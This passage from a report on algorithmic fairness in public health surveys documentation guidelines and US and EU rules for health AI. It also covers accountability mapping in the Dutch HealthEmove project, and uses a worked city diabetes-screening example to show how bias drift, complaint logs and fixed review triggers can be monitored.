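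STANDING Together, an international set of recommendations, covers how to document who is in a health dataset, who is missing and what biases are known, and how its users should check for harm to particular groups. In the city, this would reveal the missing diagnoses in B, which a table of detection rates would hide. FUTURE-AI, a 2025 guideline for trustworthy AI in health care, covers a system's whole life, from early discussions with stakeholders to monitoring in use. Altamirano and colleagues consider it too high-level to help public health researchers report bias.

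The guidelines by Pinto and colleagues fit the city's programme best because they are for population and public health. They recommend publishing false positive and false negative rates for subgroups, describing how each population is represented in the training data, and writing summaries in plain language. They also recommend the most consultation, with community members helping to choose the label and the variables. But they do not recommend that authors name the fairness notions they considered and rejected, so a team could follow all five recommendations without explaining why it preferred equal detection to finding the most cases.

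Pinto and colleagues warn that excessive documentation requirements could slow the response to an outbreak, and suggest that agencies with few resources start with shorter documents and concentrate on high-risk uses. In an emergency, the city could publish a single page with the decision, the fairness notion, the counts for each group and the name of the person responsible, and add the rest later.

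### What the law requires

In the United States, federal rules on disclosure are about to weaken. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include its intended population, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The requirement was partly meant to let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

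In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes this requirement and a duty on developers to manage the tools' risks. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which was scheduled for 28 October, and some parts take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the requirement for information on AI tools.

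Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that when ONC proposed the change, it argued that this information had no demonstrated clinical utility. That may be true for a doctor with ten minutes per patient, but an evaluator can use a description of the training data to decide which groups to check first. Buyers can still demand this information in their contracts. Runquist offers hospital leaders sample clauses and an equity checklist to complete before they buy a tool. A large hospital system has the bargaining power to insist on such clauses, but a small health department may not.

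Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Organisations that use such tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025 a court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. It did not strike down the section on decision tools, and a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are still in force.

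This section's scope is too narrow for public health. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it covers tools that support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts. The Rhode Island overdose map directs outreach workers to neighbourhoods, so it may fall outside the section, although the general ban would still apply to a federally funded programme. The duty to look for discrimination also doesn't include publishing the results.

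The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services. Developers must examine their data for bias and monitor the system after sale, and many public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, so an agency needs to check the current date for its type of system. Altamirano and colleagues point out that the Act covers public health only to a limited extent and does not require researchers in the field to report bias.

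Consultation is the weakest part of these rules. In the UK, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) recommends involving diverse communities early in health service AI, but this is not binding. An agency that wants residents to influence which notion of fairness it uses will usually have to go beyond its legal requirements.

### Deciding who must act

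Even a well-documented gap can persist if everyone assumes somebody else will deal with it. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* examines this problem in HealthEmove, a Dutch project building an app for refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented migrants to carry their health records. The researchers interviewed 11 professionals connected to the project, using 22 prompts about fairness, including who has the main expertise, how the team notices problems and whether discussion leads to action.

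Participants considered fairness important, but many did not know what they themselves should do about it. Technical staff more often named tests and documentation, while managers tended to assume that technical or outside experts had the knowledge. People usually shared advice in meetings and conversations, so it could be lost when someone left.

The researchers then mapped who does the work for each of the 22 tasks, who is accountable for it, and whom the team should consult or inform. Several people could share the work, but exactly one role was accountable for each task. In the city, an analyst could compute the detection rates and the programme director could be accountable for them. The team could consult the nurses and a residents' group before moving any visits, and would inform the council.

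Such a map can show that someone who might discover a problem lacks the authority to fix it. This was true of HealthEmove's junior researcher, who had to carry out several of the tasks but was not accountable for any. The researchers wrote a two-page guide for the role, with situations to watch for and people to contact. The junior researcher and a close colleague rated most of it highly, but the guidance on taking a problem to someone more senior got some of the lowest marks for usability, 4 and 3 out of 5.

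The study has not shown that the map makes a system fairer. HealthEmove was still redesigning its app, three of the 11 people who rated the prompts were co-authors, and the researchers didn't interview any of the migrants the app is meant for. Still, the map takes few resources to make, and an agency that can't fill in the "accountable" column finds out that it hasn't settled who is accountable before anyone is harmed.

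### Watching for drift

A system that was fair at launch can become unfair without anyone changing it. Pinto and colleagues use the term "bias drift" for predictions that become less accurate or more skewed over time, often because the population or its access to care has changed. They recommend checking performance in each group at regular intervals and after every major update.

Suppose a new housing estate opens in A with 1,000 residents, of whom 100 have undiagnosed diabetes. Their medical records have not reached the city, so the model gives them all low scores and flags none of them. Nurses still make 900 visits in the rest of A and find 510 cases. The share of visits that find a case stays at 57%, so the nurses notice nothing. But A now has 1,100 cases, so its detection rate has fallen to 46%, below the guaranteed minimum.

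Random tests would probably not reveal this. If nurses tested 500 people in A whom the model had not flagged, they could expect to find about 29 cases, compared with 27 before the estate opened, a difference well within chance. A count of flagged residents by neighbourhood would reveal the problem at once, because the model flags 9% of residents in the rest of A and none on the estate. Checks on who gets flagged need no test results, so the city can run them every month and run the slower checks on detection once or twice a year.

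The remedy also depends on the cause. The city could bring A back to 50% with about 130 extra visits to those with the next-highest scores in the older neighbourhoods. The average would look fine, but nurses would still visit nobody on the estate. Obtaining the missing records would address the underlying problem.

### Complaints as data

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. One HealthEmove participant suggested that customer service staff keep a log of complaints about fairness and that the team discuss it every week. For each complaint or request for a review, the city could record the neighbourhood, the problem, whether the model had flagged the person, and what the city did about it. If two people from the new estate called to ask why no nurse had come, that would be enough reason to look at the map of flagged residents.

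The number of complaints is a poor measure of unfairness. Ten complaints from A and two from B would not show that the city treats A worse, because people without immigration papers may be afraid to call, others may not speak the language of the phone line, and most people the model misses don't know they are ill. The city should follow up what callers report but never take a lack of complaints as evidence that there are no problems. It can also ask outreach workers and community groups to pass on problems from people who won't call.

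### Dates and triggers for review

HealthEmove participants also discussed a hypothetical model that was about 21 percentage points more accurate for women aged 60 and over than for other adults. On a five-point scale, they rated the importance of acting at 4.2 on average, but their confidence that the team would identify and interpret such a problem at only 3.3. One said, "I don't think the monitoring will be done." An agency can make missed monitoring less likely by setting dates and limits before the system goes into use.

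Setting a limit also means deciding how to handle uncertainty in the measured rate. If the true detection rate in A is 51%, a measurement based on 1,000 cases will fall below 50% about a quarter of the time by chance. The city could avoid such false alarms by acting only when the whole confidence interval is below 50%, but the measured rate would then have to drop to about 47%, and the delay would harm people in A. A reasonable compromise is to test more as soon as the measured rate falls below 50%, and to move visits unless the new results bring it back up.

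The city can calculate another limit from the figures it already has. Let d be the share of people nurses miss in B whom doctors diagnose within a year. Under the most-cases plan, 66.75% + 33.25% × d of people with diabetes in B get a diagnosis, compared with 75.5% in A. Under equal detection, the figures are 60% + 40% × d in B and 80% in A. At the current d of 25%, the most-cases plan leaves the smaller gap. The two plans leave equal gaps when d is about 39%, and above that equal detection leaves the smaller one. The most-cases plan would still diagnose about 37 more people, so the city would have to reopen the question with residents.

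| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in A | Below 50% | Do more tests within a month, and move visits back to A unless the rate recovers |
| Share of missed people in B whom doctors diagnose | Above 39% | Compare the plans again and consult both districts |
| Flagged residents by neighbourhood | None in a neighbourhood | Check for missing records |
| Complaints | Two about the same problem in a month | Investigate and tell the callers what the city found |
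| The model or its data | Any major change | Recompute every metric before using the new version |
| The address list | Another agency gains access | Stop the visits the same day |

Limits like these catch only the problems that someone foresaw, so the city should also hold a full review after a year, even if no limit has been crossed. It could also end the visits after two years unless the council votes to renew them, so that the people who want to keep the model have to produce the figures.
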